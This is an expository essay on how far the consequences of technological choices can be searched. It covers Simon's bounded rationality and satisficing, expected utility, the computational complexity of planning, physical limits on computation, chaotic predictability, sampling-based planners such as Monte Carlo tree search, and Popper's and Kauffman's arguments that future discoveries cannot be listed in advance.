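# How far the consequences of technological choices can be searched, and whether to hand the search to machines

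## What does it mean to search the consequences of a technological choice?

A technological choice is a decision about which technology to develop, fund, permit or adopt. A government makes one when it divides a research budget, a company when it picks a product to build, and a village when it decides whether to deepen its well. Searching the consequences of a choice means working out beforehand what could follow from each option, what further choices would then arise, and what could follow from those. The decision-maker can then compare the options by the futures they might lead to.

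Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have all studied this problem in decision theory, the study of how agents choose and how they ought to. They agree that for most choices of any importance, nobody can complete the search. Planners therefore have to decide how to choose when they cannot finish, and whether to hand the search to machines, which can examine far more futures than a person can.

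### The five jobs in a decision

A decision of this sort involves five jobs: setting a criterion, listing the options, tracing the consequences of each, judging the resulting futures by the criterion, and choosing. The criterion is the rule for ranking futures as better or worse, for example by lives saved, national income, or some mixture. A person buying a bicycle does all five jobs, but in a large organisation they often fall to different people. A legislature sets the criterion, a panel of scientists lists the options, analysts trace the consequences and score the futures, and a minister chooses. Because the jobs can be separated, a planner can hand over some of them and keep the rest.

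In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American social scientist Herbert Simon formally listed the parts of a choice: a set of alternatives, a set of possible outcomes, a pay-off function that assigns a value to each outcome, and information about which outcomes can follow from each alternative, with probabilities where the agent has them. He also distinguished the alternatives that exist from the smaller set that the agent considers. A research programme that nobody considers cannot be chosen, however carefully analysts trace the consequences of the others.

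The jobs rarely run in a neat order. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2026) describes an agency that is thinking of deepening a village well. The agency adds up the cost of drilling and a stronger pump, then estimates how more water would affect local prices for water, crops and labour. It may then notice that a deeper well could lower the water table under neighbouring villages. Tracing this consequence gives the agency a new option, paying for a groundwater survey before drilling. It also means the criterion must be reconsidered, because somebody has to decide whether the neighbours' losses count.

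### Search trees and how fast they grow

The standard way to trace the consequences of a choice is with a search tree, a diagram that starts from the present situation and branches into the available choices, the possible outcomes of each, the choices available after each outcome, and so on. A path is one complete route through the tree. The branching factor is the number of continuations at each step, and the horizon is how many steps or years ahead the search looks. Exhaustive search examines every path up to the horizon.

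Suppose a government funds one of 10 research programmes every five years for 50 years, and each programme can end in success, a partial result or failure. Each funding round can then go 10 × 3 = 30 ways, so ten rounds give 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, paths. A computer that examined a million paths a second would need about 19 years, and the government would have to make its next three funding decisions before the computer finished. Adding two more rounds would multiply the work by 900.

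| Funding rounds | Years ahead | Paths | Time at a million paths a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10 | 900 | under a thousandth of a second |
| 5 | 25 | 24.3 million | 24 seconds |
| 8 | 40 | 6.6 × 10¹¹ | about 8 days |
| 10 | 50 | 5.9 × 10¹⁴ | about 19 years |
| 12 | 60 | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ | about 17,000 years |

The example is small. If the government funded two different programmes in each round, it would have 45 possible pairs, each with 9 combined outcomes, which makes 405 continuations a round and about 10²⁶ paths over the 50 years. A faster machine helps, but the tree soon grows too large for it. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs, has results on the limits of what faster hardware and better algorithms can do.

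Looking only 25 years ahead would cut the search in the table to 24 seconds, but each path would then stop at a half-finished position, where some programmes have succeeded, some have failed, and money remains to spend. The planner would have to put a value on that position without following it further. Simon described this difficulty in 1955, using the example of a chess player with a limited planning horizon. The player must estimate how good the position at the horizon is, because computing its value precisely would require searching beyond the horizon. Hammond makes this estimate an explicit part of the theory. Wherever the planner cuts off a branch, the planner attaches a "subjective evaluation", a number standing for what a full analysis of the missing part would have yielded. A shorter horizon therefore reduces computation but requires more guesswork.

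### The ideal of expected utility

If a planner did have the whole tree, with a probability on every outcome and a value on every final position, the orthodox rule for choosing would be to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how desirable an outcome is. As the philosopher Orri Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, explains it, the planner multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products:

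EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃ + …

Suppose that in the last funding round, programme A has a 20% chance of an outcome worth 100, a 50% chance of one worth 20 and a 30% chance of nothing. Its expected utility is 20 + 10 + 0 = 30. If no other programme scores higher, the government should fund A, and its position before that round is worth 30. The planner can then step back one round, use such values in place of final outcomes, and repeat until reaching the present. A complete plan for the ten rounds specifies what to fund after every sequence of successes and failures, and the example allows 10²⁹⁵²⁴ different plans. Working backwards finds the best plan without comparing them one by one, but it would still take the 19 years because it has to visit the end of every path.

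To apply the rule, the planner must also have a complete list of options and outcomes, a probability for each outcome, and a single scale for comparing all outcomes, none of which the arithmetic supplies.

### Bounded rationality and satisficing

Simon doubted that anyone decides in this way. In his 1955 paper, he wrote that there was no evidence that people perform the required computations in choices of any complexity. The statistician I. J. Good had remarked in 1952 that the rules of rational behaviour take time and effort to apply, but Simon gave the first systematic account of how an agent could choose without meeting the ideal. He came to use the term "bounded rationality" for choice by an agent whose information, time and computing power are limited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* dates that term to 1957; the 1955 paper has "limited" rationality.

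In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) named search and satisficing as the two central concepts of his theory. The agent has to search for options because it does not start with a list of them. To satisfice, it sets an aspiration level, a standard for what would be good enough, examines options as they turn up, and takes the first one that meets the standard. The aspiration level rises when good options come easily and falls when they do not.

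Simon's 1955 example was a person selling a house, who receives offers one at a time and must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Simon showed in an appendix how to calculate the acceptance price that maximises the expected sale price. But the calculation requires the probability distribution of offers for every later day, which no ordinary seller has. Simon's seller instead starts with a high price and adjusts it in response to the offers until somebody meets it.

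When a choice has several possible outcomes, the agent first marks the outcomes that would be satisfactory, then looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all among them. An official in the funding example would look for a programme that is acceptable whether it succeeds, half succeeds or fails. The official doesn't need probabilities, and doesn't need to compare such a programme with the rest once it is found. If no programme on the list qualifies, the official either lowers the standard or looks for programmes beyond the list.

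This kind of procedure can greatly reduce the search. Simon tried it on two positions from the middle of a chess game. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but he was able to decide after examining fewer than 100. His rough experiment shows that a player can reach a decision after such a small search, but he didn't report how good the moves were.

A companion paper in 1956 turned from the agent to its environment, and suggested that environments have regularities that let simple methods work. In *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022) trace their field to this suggestion. For example, someone who wants to tighten a screw does not test every tool in the box, because tools have settled uses and the screwdriver is nearly always right. Such rules of thumb are less dependable for technological choices, because they work as long as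 the regularities behind them hold, and a new technology can change the conditions that made them reliable.

Hammond disputes that a rational agent should settle for good enough. He argues that if an option meets the aspiration level quickly and easily, the level was too low. In his view, the agent should satisfice when choosing how much detail to put into the model, then find the best option within it. On the funding problem, Hammond's planner would cut the tree to a manageable size and optimise over what remains. In his lecture, Simon had counted that as one form of satisficing. The other form keeps a more realistic picture of the world and looks for a satisfactory answer in it. Simon held that neither form beats the other in general. This seems right, since the better choice depends on whether an error in the model or in the search would do more harm. A planner who optimises over a 25-year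 tree gets an exact answer that may rest on bad guesses about year 25, while one who keeps the richer picture may stop at a programme when a much better one was next on the list. Another theory of when to stop searching depends on estimating the value of more search, which is itself hard.

### Risk, deep uncertainty and unawareness

In the example so far, the government knows the three outcomes of every programme. Planners often know less than this, and the methods they can use depend on how much they know.

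Risk is the most favourable case, because the decision-maker knows the probabilities or can reasonably act as if they were known. Stefánsson gives the example of a patient considering an operation that has succeeded for 99% of a million physiologically similar patients. Nobody knows the true chance for this patient, but 99% is a sensible number to act on. Mature technologies with long records are often like this, and expected utility suits them well.

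Under deep uncertainty, decision-makers do not know, or do not agree on, which model describes the world or what the probabilities are. For example, a government may have to decide which low-carbon power source to back for the next 50 years. Its advisers can name many of the relevant factors, such as construction costs, the price of storage, future demand and the climate itself. But they disagree about how these affect one another, and no record of past cases can settle the odds. An analyst can still compute an expected utility from one adviser's numbers, but another adviser's numbers may reverse the ranking. For such problems, Lempert, Popper and Bankes proposed in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (RAND Corporation, 2003) to ask which actions today would serve long-term interests across a vast range of plausible futures, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring.

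Unawareness is the state of not having thought of a possibility. Stefánsson's example is solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. It plausibly has important outcomes that nobody has considered yet, and there are presumably ways of responding to climate change that nobody has considered either. An outcome the planner thinks unlikely still has a branch in the tree, with a low probability that the planner can raise when evidence comes in, but an outcome nobody has thought of has no branch. Planners may well suspect that branches are missing, especially with a new technology, and formal theories of unawareness are attempts to work out what they can do with that suspicion.

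### Three different limits

It helps to keep apart three reasons why a search may fall short, because they call for different remedies.

A search may fail because there are too many paths to check. The funding example fails only for this reason, since it specifies every option and outcome. More computing power, better algorithms and a shorter horizon all directly address this limit.

There may be paths that nobody can list. If nobody had thought of the aquifer, the agency with the well could have analysed drilling costs and village prices to any depth and still missed the effect on the neighbours' water. More computation on the same tree would only have given a more precise answer to an incomplete problem. The tree needed new branches, which can come from outside critics, experiments or experience with similar projects.

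There may also be paths whose value nobody can judge, even when the path is clear. Expected utility theory requires the planner to be able to rank any two outcomes, and Stefánsson notes that this requirement is far less compelling for a pair like curing cancer and eradicating poverty than for two pension plans. Values can also change along the way. Simon's 1955 example was that people don't know how well they like cheese until they have eaten it. People who have lived with a technology for 30 years may judge it by standards its first funders did not hold.

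Simon had already met this limit in 1934–35, when he studied how Milwaukee ran its public playgrounds. Two officials shared the task and appeared to agree on its objectives, yet they quarrelled constantly over how to split money between maintaining the grounds and supervising the children's play. His economics books suggested that they should balance the return on a dollar of maintenance against the return on a dollar of supervision. Simon concluded that they could not, because they had no measure of the return. One official saw a playground as a green space in a grey city, and the other saw it as a place where children played together under adult guidance.

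## Could a powerful enough computer examine every path?

A computer could examine every path in a small problem. The ten-round funding tree has about 590 trillion paths, and a computer that examined a trillion a second would finish in about ten minutes. But each added round multiplies the work by 30, and real choices have more options and more possible outcomes than this example. Beyond a modest size, no computer could examine every path, for reasons that come from complexity theory, physics and the study of chaos. Some of these reasons are theorems, while others rest on conjectures that most specialists believe but nobody has proved. All of them matter less to a planner who would accept a good plan than to one who insists on the best.

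### Plans are bigger than paths

A plan has to cover every way events could go, because the right programme to fund in round four may depend on what failed in round two. In the funding example, a plan contains one decision for the first round. Each round can end in three ways, so the plan needs three decisions for the second round, nine for the third, and 19,683 for the tenth. That makes 29,524 decisions in total, each with ten options, which gives 10²⁹⁵²⁴ possible plans.

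A plan that reacts to events can be worth its extra size. *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk, 1997) gives the example of building a sand castle. Each attempt to dig a moat works half the time. Building the castle works half the time with a moat and a quarter of the time without one. Digging twice and then building, whatever happens, succeeds 43.75% of the time. Digging until a moat appears, up to three times, and then building succeeds 46.875% of the time and takes only 1.75 digs on average.

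A computer that works backwards from the last round doesn't have to compare whole plans, but it still has to visit each position once. There are about 610 trillion positions, including the end points.

A computer can often do much better by merging positions. Suppose the only thing that matters about the past is the best result each programme has had so far: never funded, failure, partial result or success. Ten programmes then have 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible states between them, and many different histories lead to the same state. The computer evaluates each state once per round instead of evaluating every history separately. With 30 continuations per state and ten rounds, this takes about 315 million calculations, which cuts the running time from 19 years to five minutes at the original speed.

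This method, dynamic programming, fails when it takes many variables to describe the state. With 100 programmes on the list instead of ten, there are 4¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁶⁰. If the description consists of yes-or-no facts, each new fact doubles the number of states. Twenty facts give about a million states, and 300 give about 10⁹⁰, more than the usual estimate for atoms in the observable universe. A serious description of a country's energy system would need far more than 300 facts. The planner can leave some out, but may omit the one that matters, as the agency with the well nearly omitted the neighbours' water table.

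### Sorting problems by difficulty

To judge whether a cleverer method could avoid this, complexity theorists ask how the work grows with the length n of the problem's description. For a description of length 100, work that grows like n³ takes about a million steps, while work that grows like 2ⁿ takes about 10³⁰. Theorists call growth like n³ polynomial and generally treat it as manageable. They also sort problems into classes. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class.

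| Class | What it contains | A planning problem complete for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | Problems a computer can solve in polynomial time | Finding the best policy when the planner has a list of all states and always sees the current one |
| NP | Problems where a computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time, even if finding one is hard | The same, when the planner sees nothing along the way |
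| PP | Problems of deciding whether more than half of a huge set of cases come out well | Deciding whether a given sequence of actions is likely enough to succeed |
| PSPACE | Problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Deciding whether any plan reaches a goal, when every action has a certain effect |
| EXP | Problems a computer can solve in exponential time | The same, when actions have uncertain effects and the plan can be of any size |

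Each class contains the ones above it. As Goldsmith and colleagues note, theorists have proved that P is smaller than EXP, so at least one step in the chain must be a real increase in difficulty. Specialists expect every step to be one, but no one has proved it. Whether P equals NP, for example, was still an open question in early December 2026. So if a planning problem is NP-complete or PSPACE-complete, no fast general method for it exists unless a widely held conjecture is false. If the problem is EXP-complete, the proof that P is smaller than EXP already rules out such a method.

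### What the theorems establish about planning

Even the simplest case is hard. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied a world described by a list of true-or-false conditions. Each action has some conditions that must hold before it and some that it changes. The planner knows the full starting state, every action works as expected, and the only question is whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal. Bylander proved that answering this question is PSPACE-complete, even if each action has only two preconditions and two effects.

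The search is difficult partly because the shortest plan may be exponentially long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one, 64 discs need about 18 billion billion moves. A computer can decide whether a plan exists without storing one. To check whether N steps can lead from A to B, it tries every possible halfway state C and checks whether half the steps can lead from A to C and the other half from C to B. It splits each half in the same way. For the 64-disc puzzle, it needs to keep only about 64 states in memory at a time, but it would take far too long to be practical.

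Bylander also looked for restrictions that would make planning easy. If actions can make conditions true but never false, no plan needs more steps than there are conditions, and the problem drops to NP-complete. Technologies seldom meet this restriction, since they regularly undo things that somebody wanted to keep. Bylander needed severe restrictions to reach polynomial time, such as requiring that actions have no preconditions. Later work found that some of his restricted cases of practical interest are manageable if the plan is short.

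The difficulty of planning also depends on how much the planner can see. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) considers problems where chance affects the result of each action. If the planner always sees the current state, finding the best policy takes time polynomial in the number of states. If the planner sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete. If the planner sees nothing, the problem is easier, NP-complete, because the planner needs only one fixed sequence of actions. A planner with partial information, like most people who make technological choices, has to decide what to do after every possible sequence of observations.

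A government probably couldn't solve the problem by running one enormous computation in advance and quickly looking up the results from then on. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that for partly observed problems, there is most likely no way to follow the best policy with quick calculations, even after unlimited preparation.

They measure a problem's size by its number of states, which can be astronomical. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, instead measured it by the length of a compact description, such as a list of 300 facts and the effects of each action on them. They had earlier found that deciding whether a good enough plan exists is then EXP-complete in general, and PSPACE-complete if plans may run for only a polynomial number of steps. Some of these plans would be too long to write down, so in 1998 they studied short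 ones. Even then, deciding whether a given sequence of actions is likely enough to succeed is PP-complete, because a plan whose result depends on 100 coin flips has 2¹⁰⁰ cases, and its chance of success is the share of those that succeed.

Splitting the work among several people can make the problem harder. If they share a goal but each sees different facts, and they cannot simply pool what they know, the problem is at least as hard as anything in NEXP, a class that contains EXP. It is therefore provably intractable, whether or not P equals NP.

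If there is no limit on the length of a plan, the problem may be beyond any computer. *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey of the field, reports a 1999 result by Madani and colleagues about planners who act under uncertainty and cannot observe the results. No program can correctly determine in every case whether some plan exceeds a given probability of success. A program can try all plans of one step, then two, then three, and stop when it finds one that is good enough. But if it has found none after a billion steps, there is in general no way to compute whether it should continue. This is true even for a problem with seven states and five actions, and for approximate versions of the question. Setting a limit on plan length removes the difficulty, because there are then only finitely many plans to try. Planners always have some limit in practice, so I give this result less weight than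 the others, which still apply when the limit is short.

### The physical ceiling

Physics limits how much any machine can compute, whatever method it uses. Hans-Joachim Bremermann, a mathematician and biophysicist, conjectured in 1962 that no system can process more than about 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second for each gram of its mass. According to *Transcomputational Problems*, he called a problem "transcomputational" if it needed more than 10⁹³ bits of processing, roughly what a computer the size of the Earth could have processed in the Earth's lifetime.

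Other physicists criticised Bremermann's derivation for misreading the uncertainty principle. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) gives a sounder derivation, in which a system with average energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. One kilogram of matter, with all its mass converted to energy, could therefore perform about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the work among many processors does not raise the total, because each processor then has less energy and runs more slowly.

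In a year, such a machine could perform about 1.7 × 10⁵⁸ operations. If it needed only one operation per path, it could search a tree with a branching factor of 30 to a depth of 39 steps, since 30³⁹ is below that number and 30⁴⁰ is above it.

| Computer | Operations | Steps at branching factor 30 | Steps at branching factor 405 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A million paths a second, for a year | 3 × 10¹³ | 9 | 5 |
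| One kilogram at Lloyd's limit, for a year | 1.7 × 10⁵⁸ | 39 | 22 |
| The mass of the Earth at Lloyd's limit, for a year | 10⁸³ | 56 | 31 |
| The whole universe up to now | 10¹²⁰ | 81 | 46 |

The last row uses another of Lloyd's estimates, which *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) reports as the most that the universe may have computed so far. The right-hand column shows the funding example when the government backs two programmes at a time. Backing two programmes instead of one reduces the depth the one-kilogram machine can search by 17 steps, the same number that increasing its mass to that of the Earth would add.

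No engineer expects to come near these figures, and the true ceiling may be lower. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives bounds a thousand times tighter for parallel computers and a billion times tighter for serial ones, but these reduce the 39 steps only to 37 and 33, respectively. Quantum search would change the depths in the table more, at best doubling them, because it can find an item in an unordered list of N items in about √N steps.

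However, a huge number of possibilities does not by itself make a problem hard. There are about 10¹⁵⁸ ways to order 100 numbers, far more than a computer the size of the universe could have checked by now, yet a standard sorting program puts them in order with fewer than 600 comparisons. The physical limit on computation rules out checking every possibility, but only the complexity results bear on whether there is a shortcut.

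### Chaos and the prediction horizon

So far the computer has had an accurate model to search. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting data grow exponentially, and after a while a prediction is worthless even if the model is perfect. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues (2001), in *Predictability*, give the standard formula for how long that takes. If the initial error is δ and small errors grow at a rate λ, the error after time t is about δe^(λt). Setting this equal to Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, and solving for the time gives

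T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Because the forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of the data's accuracy, better data extend it slowly. Making the initial error ten times smaller adds ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, however good the data already were. Suppose errors double every two days and the initial error is 1% of the tolerable one. The forecast then lasts about 13 days. With data ten times better it lasts about 20 days, and with data a hundred times better, about 27.

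*How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) notes that forecasters often assume useful predictions last two or three times 1/λ. By the formula, predictions last that long when the initial error is between a seventh and a twentieth of the tolerable error, so the rule may not hold when measurements are much more accurate.

The formula is also only an approximation, since it describes the average growth of very small errors. Much of the review by Boffetta and colleagues covers larger errors and systems whose laws are uncertain. Even for weather, which is well studied, the limit of prediction is unsettled. Meteorologists have long put it at about two weeks, because errors at small scales grow fast and spread to larger ones. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) describes adjusting the starting data for GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, to reduce the errors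 in its forecasts. With the adjusted data, GraphCast's forecasts remained useful for up to 27.5 days.

This is weaker evidence against the two-week limit than it looks. The adjustment relies on knowing what the weather turned out to be, so forecasters could not make it in advance. When the researchers gave the adjusted starting data to another model, Pangu-Weather, its forecasts improved much less, which suggests that part of the adjustment compensated for GraphCast's faults. A follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), uses a version of GraphCast whose one-degree grid, about 110 kilometres at the equator, is too coarse to represent the smaller processes that supposedly set the limit. The researchers confine their conclusions to large-scale weather.

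How much of this applies to technological choices is unclear. Nobody has measured λ for the development of an industry. Small accidents, such as which of two designs gets an early lead, can have large effects. But some broad quantities may be predictable even when the details are not, just as a forecaster can be confident that July will be warmer than January without knowing the weather on any particular day.

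### Computational irreducibility

The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram makes a broader claim, that some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can predict what they will do substantially faster than running them step by step. His standard examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change according to a fixed rule. In rule 90, each cell's new colour depends only on whether its two neighbours differ, and a formula directly gives the colour of any cell at any later step. Wolfram found no such formula for rule 30, which is hardly more complicated.

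Wolfram (2002), in *A New Kind of Science*, argues that developing technology by searching simple programs for a particular useful behaviour may take an irreducibly large amount of work, and that the searcher can get stuck. He recommends doing basic science instead, by studying the behaviour of many systems and building a library of results to look through when a purpose arises, as chemists already do with substances.

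The theorem that separates P from EXP also proves part of the claim, that some computations have no large shortcut. But Wolfram's general thesis, that irreducibility is common among systems whose behaviour isn't obviously simple, is a hypothesis he supports mainly with computer experiments. It gives no test for whether a given economy or research field is irreducible. Even if one is, a planner might need only a coarse prediction about it, which could still be possible.

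### Good answers from small samples

The complexity results concern the hardest cases and exact answers. Deciding whether a plan has more than a 50% chance of success is hard when the true figure might be 50.0000001%. A planner who needs to know the chance only to within about one percentage point can simulate the plan 10,000 times and count the successes. That number of simulations is enough whether there are a thousand possible cases or 2¹⁰⁰.

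*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) turned this observation into a method for choosing actions. The planner needs a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a randomly drawn next state and a reward. From the present state, the method simulates each of the k available actions C times. It repeats this from every resulting state, to a depth of H steps. It then works backwards, averaging the samples for each action and choosing the action with the best average.

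The computation required is about (kC)^H, which doesn't depend on the number of possible states. Suppose each of the ten funding programmes could end in any of a million ways. A full tree would have ten million continuations a round, while a tree with 20 samples for each programme would have 200. The method works because the planner needs only the average value of the outcomes, not their whole distribution, and a modest sample gives a decent estimate of an average.

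But the number of simulated futures still grows exponentially with H. At a million simulated futures a second, the sampled tree takes 8 seconds for three rounds, nearly four days for five, and about three billion years for ten. Kearns and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this exponential growth without further assumptions about the problem. Their guarantee of near-optimal choices also requires a huge amount of computation. With ten actions, rewards that lose a tenth of their value at each step, and a permitted shortfall of a tenth of the greatest possible total, their formula requires a depth of 79 and some 59 billion samples of each action, or about 10⁹³⁰ simulated futures in all. In practice, people who use the method take far fewer samples and give up the guarantee.

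Monte Carlo tree search chooses its samples more selectively. It starts from the present position and moves down the tree, preferring branches that have done well so far but sometimes trying ones it has seldom visited. When it reaches a new position, it adds that position to the tree and estimates its value. Early versions did this by playing random moves to the end of the game. The search then updates the average result for each position along the route and starts again. After thousands of repetitions, most of the search has gone into the promising branches.

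The method became famous through the board game Go. A player typically has about 250 legal moves each turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are about 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. It combined tree search with neural networks that suggested plausible moves and estimated who was winning. AlphaGo won while examining a negligible fraction of the tree and without finding provably perfect moves.

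Go is a favourable case, and in the worst case tree search can still need a number of samples that grows exponentially with depth. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) describes a planner that draws one set of next states for all actions and weights each state by how likely each action is to lead there. The tree no longer branches, and under certain conditions the computation grows only polynomially with the horizon. One condition is that the futures of different actions overlap enough for the sharing to work. That is plausible for small adjustments to a robot's movements, and the planner was tested on simulated control problems of that kind, but it is less plausible for a choice between two technologies that would lead to quite different industries.

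Sparse sampling and Monte Carlo tree search both need a simulator and a clear score. Go has both, since the rules determine what each move does and the final position determines who has won. Planners have useful simulators for parts of the world, such as electricity grids, but not for a whole society's response to a new technology. They may not have a score either, as the two officials in Milwaukee found with their playgrounds. Where a simulator does exist, more samples bring the planner closer to the best choice in the simulated world, but that world contains only the kinds of outcome its builders made it able to produce.

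## Can the possibilities be listed in advance?

Someone building a simulator can describe every possible outcome of a board game. Several philosophers and scientists have argued that nobody can do the same for technology, because some outcomes depend on discoveries that haven't been made yet, and a faster computer would not supply those discoveries. The philosopher Karl Popper claimed to prove this by logic alone. His argument establishes less than that, but what it does establish still matters to planners.

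### Popper's argument

Popper's target was historicism, his name for the view that social science should predict the course of history by finding the laws or rhythms beneath it. Marxism was a leading example. His 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which appears in Spanish in *La miseria del historicismo* (Popper, 1972), reduces the argument to five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
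2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism aims at something impossible.

In *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, McDonough (2021) illustrates the reasoning with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the population trends and resources of his day. Malthus could not have known what later generations would learn about growing food.

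Popper accepted that some social predictions are possible, such as an economist's prediction of what will happen under stated conditions. He held only that nobody can predict events to the extent that new knowledge may influence them. A planner's questions are mostly conditional, such as what will follow if the government funds a certain programme. Little new knowledge may intervene over a year or two, but a great deal will over 50 years.

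The argument depends on step 2, for which Popper gives two reasons. The first is that people cannot anticipate today what they will know only tomorrow, which he found convincing but admitted was not a proof. The second is a proof he had published elsewhere that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. To find out what it will conclude tomorrow, the predictor has to do tomorrow's work, and it finishes too late for the result to be a prediction. Popper applied the same reasoning to whole societies of people and machines that predict one another.

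### What a planner can know about a discovery beforehand

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the simpler reason is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then of course nobody has it, but it doesn't follow that any such knowledge will turn up. The writer compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will miss some exam questions because nobody can know the answers they don't know. The writer still expects plenty of surprises because of past experience. Experience seems the right basis for step 2. It supports the claim well, but the claim is then a matter of degree, and one can ask which features of a discovery are hard to foresee.

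The proof about self-prediction has more substance, but it does not rule out a fast machine predicting what slower researchers will find. If a machine worked out next year's chemistry in full detail, it would have made the discovery a year early. The society that owned the machine would not have predicted its own knowledge, as Popper says, but its planners would have what they needed. They still could not fill in the content of future discoveries without someone, or something, doing the research. A tree could show the detailed results of 50 years of science only after that research had been done.

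Neither reason applies to predictions that leave out the content of a discovery. Some people foresaw television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set. Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, holds that people can predict that a discovery will be made, and sometimes that science will solve a particular problem, but not how. He also describes a trade-off between detail and security. Someone who estimates a tree at 25 feet can be quite sure that it is between 20 and 30 feet tall, and completely sure that it is between an inch and 100 yards. Similarly, "electricity storage will be much cheaper by 2050" is a safer forecast than one that names the battery's chemistry, and it may be all that a government needs to choose between wind and nuclear power.

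Missing concepts are a worse obstacle. The ancients knew swords well, but they did not know that a sword contains carbon or conducts electricity, and they lacked the concepts needed to ask. A planner in that position cannot label the branch even vaguely. Rescher adds that discoveries often come from research with another purpose. While studying chicken cholera, Louis Pasteur accidentally gave some birds a weakened culture. They fell ill, recovered, and later survived a dose that would have killed an ordinary chicken. Whoever paid for the work might have expected to learn about cholera in poultry, but not that weakened germs can protect against disease.

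Rescher also cites the physicist Robert Millikan, who dismissed usable atomic energy soon after the chemist Frederick Soddy had speculated about atomic bombs. This example supports Rescher less well. Soddy had described the possibility and Millikan had considered it, so it was already on the list. Millikan gave it too low a probability, which is an ordinary forecasting error.

In Partisan Review (1959), the Marxist philosopher Herbert Marcuse raised a different objection to the argument. He pointed out that knowledge changes history only once a society accepts it, which happens when it meets that society's needs and suits its capabilities. An observer can study those needs and capabilities and project them forward. Ancient Mesoamericans, for example, put wheels on small figurines but, as far as archaeologists know, built no carts. Someone who knew they had no draught animals might have predicted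 this. Popper's answer is his distinction between trends and laws, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. A trend lasts only while the conditions behind it last. Astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, but human society is neither. Marcuse's point helps a planner judge which known inventions people will take up over the next decade or so. It helps less over longer periods, because new knowledge also changes what a society needs and can do.

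### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman gives another reason why the list can't be complete. He calls the things that could arise next, given what exists now, the "adjacent possible". Each new thing is an ingredient for further things, so the adjacent possible grows as people explore it. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, give the example of the Space Shuttle, which could not have arisen before rocketry. The concept is rather loose, since they also place the International Space Station in the adjacent possible of the early twentieth century, when Robert Goddard was trying to invent rocketry, although the station needed computers and much else that he did not have.

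They start from an equation for the growth in the number of distinct goods or tools:

M(t+1) = M(t) + Σ αᵢ · (M(t) choose i), summed over i = 1 to M(t)

M(t) is the number of items at time t, and "M(t) choose i" is the number of ways to pick i of them. The factor αᵢ is the share of those combinations that yield a useful new item in one step. It falls as i rises, because larger combinations are harder to find and test. Ten items allow 1,023 combinations, and 20 items allow more than a million.

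The equation is flawed because it produces fractions of items, involves no randomness, and never removes an item. Steel and colleagues therefore built a version in which new items appear at random. Their example starts with ten items and sets αᵢ = P × αⁱ, with P = 1 and α = 0.01. In each unit of time, each single item then has about a 1% chance of producing a new one, each pair about one chance in 10,000, and each triple one in a million. For M items, adding up all the combinations gives an expected 1.01ᴹ − 1 new items per unit of time.

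| Items | Possible combinations | Expected new items per unit of time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.7 |
| 500 | 3.3 × 10¹⁵⁰ | 144 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | 21,000 |

The average wait for the next item is one divided by this rate, so it falls from 9.6 units of time at ten items to 0.6 at a hundred. The waits shrink so fast that an infinite number of them add up to a finite time. In this case the number of items becomes infinite, or "explodes", after 241.73 units on average, with a standard deviation of 12.26. About 195 of those units pass before the count reaches 100, so an observer would see a long, nearly flat stretch and then a sudden climb. When Steel and colleagues also gave each item about a 1% chance of vanishing per unit of time, seven of ten simulated runs exploded and three died out.

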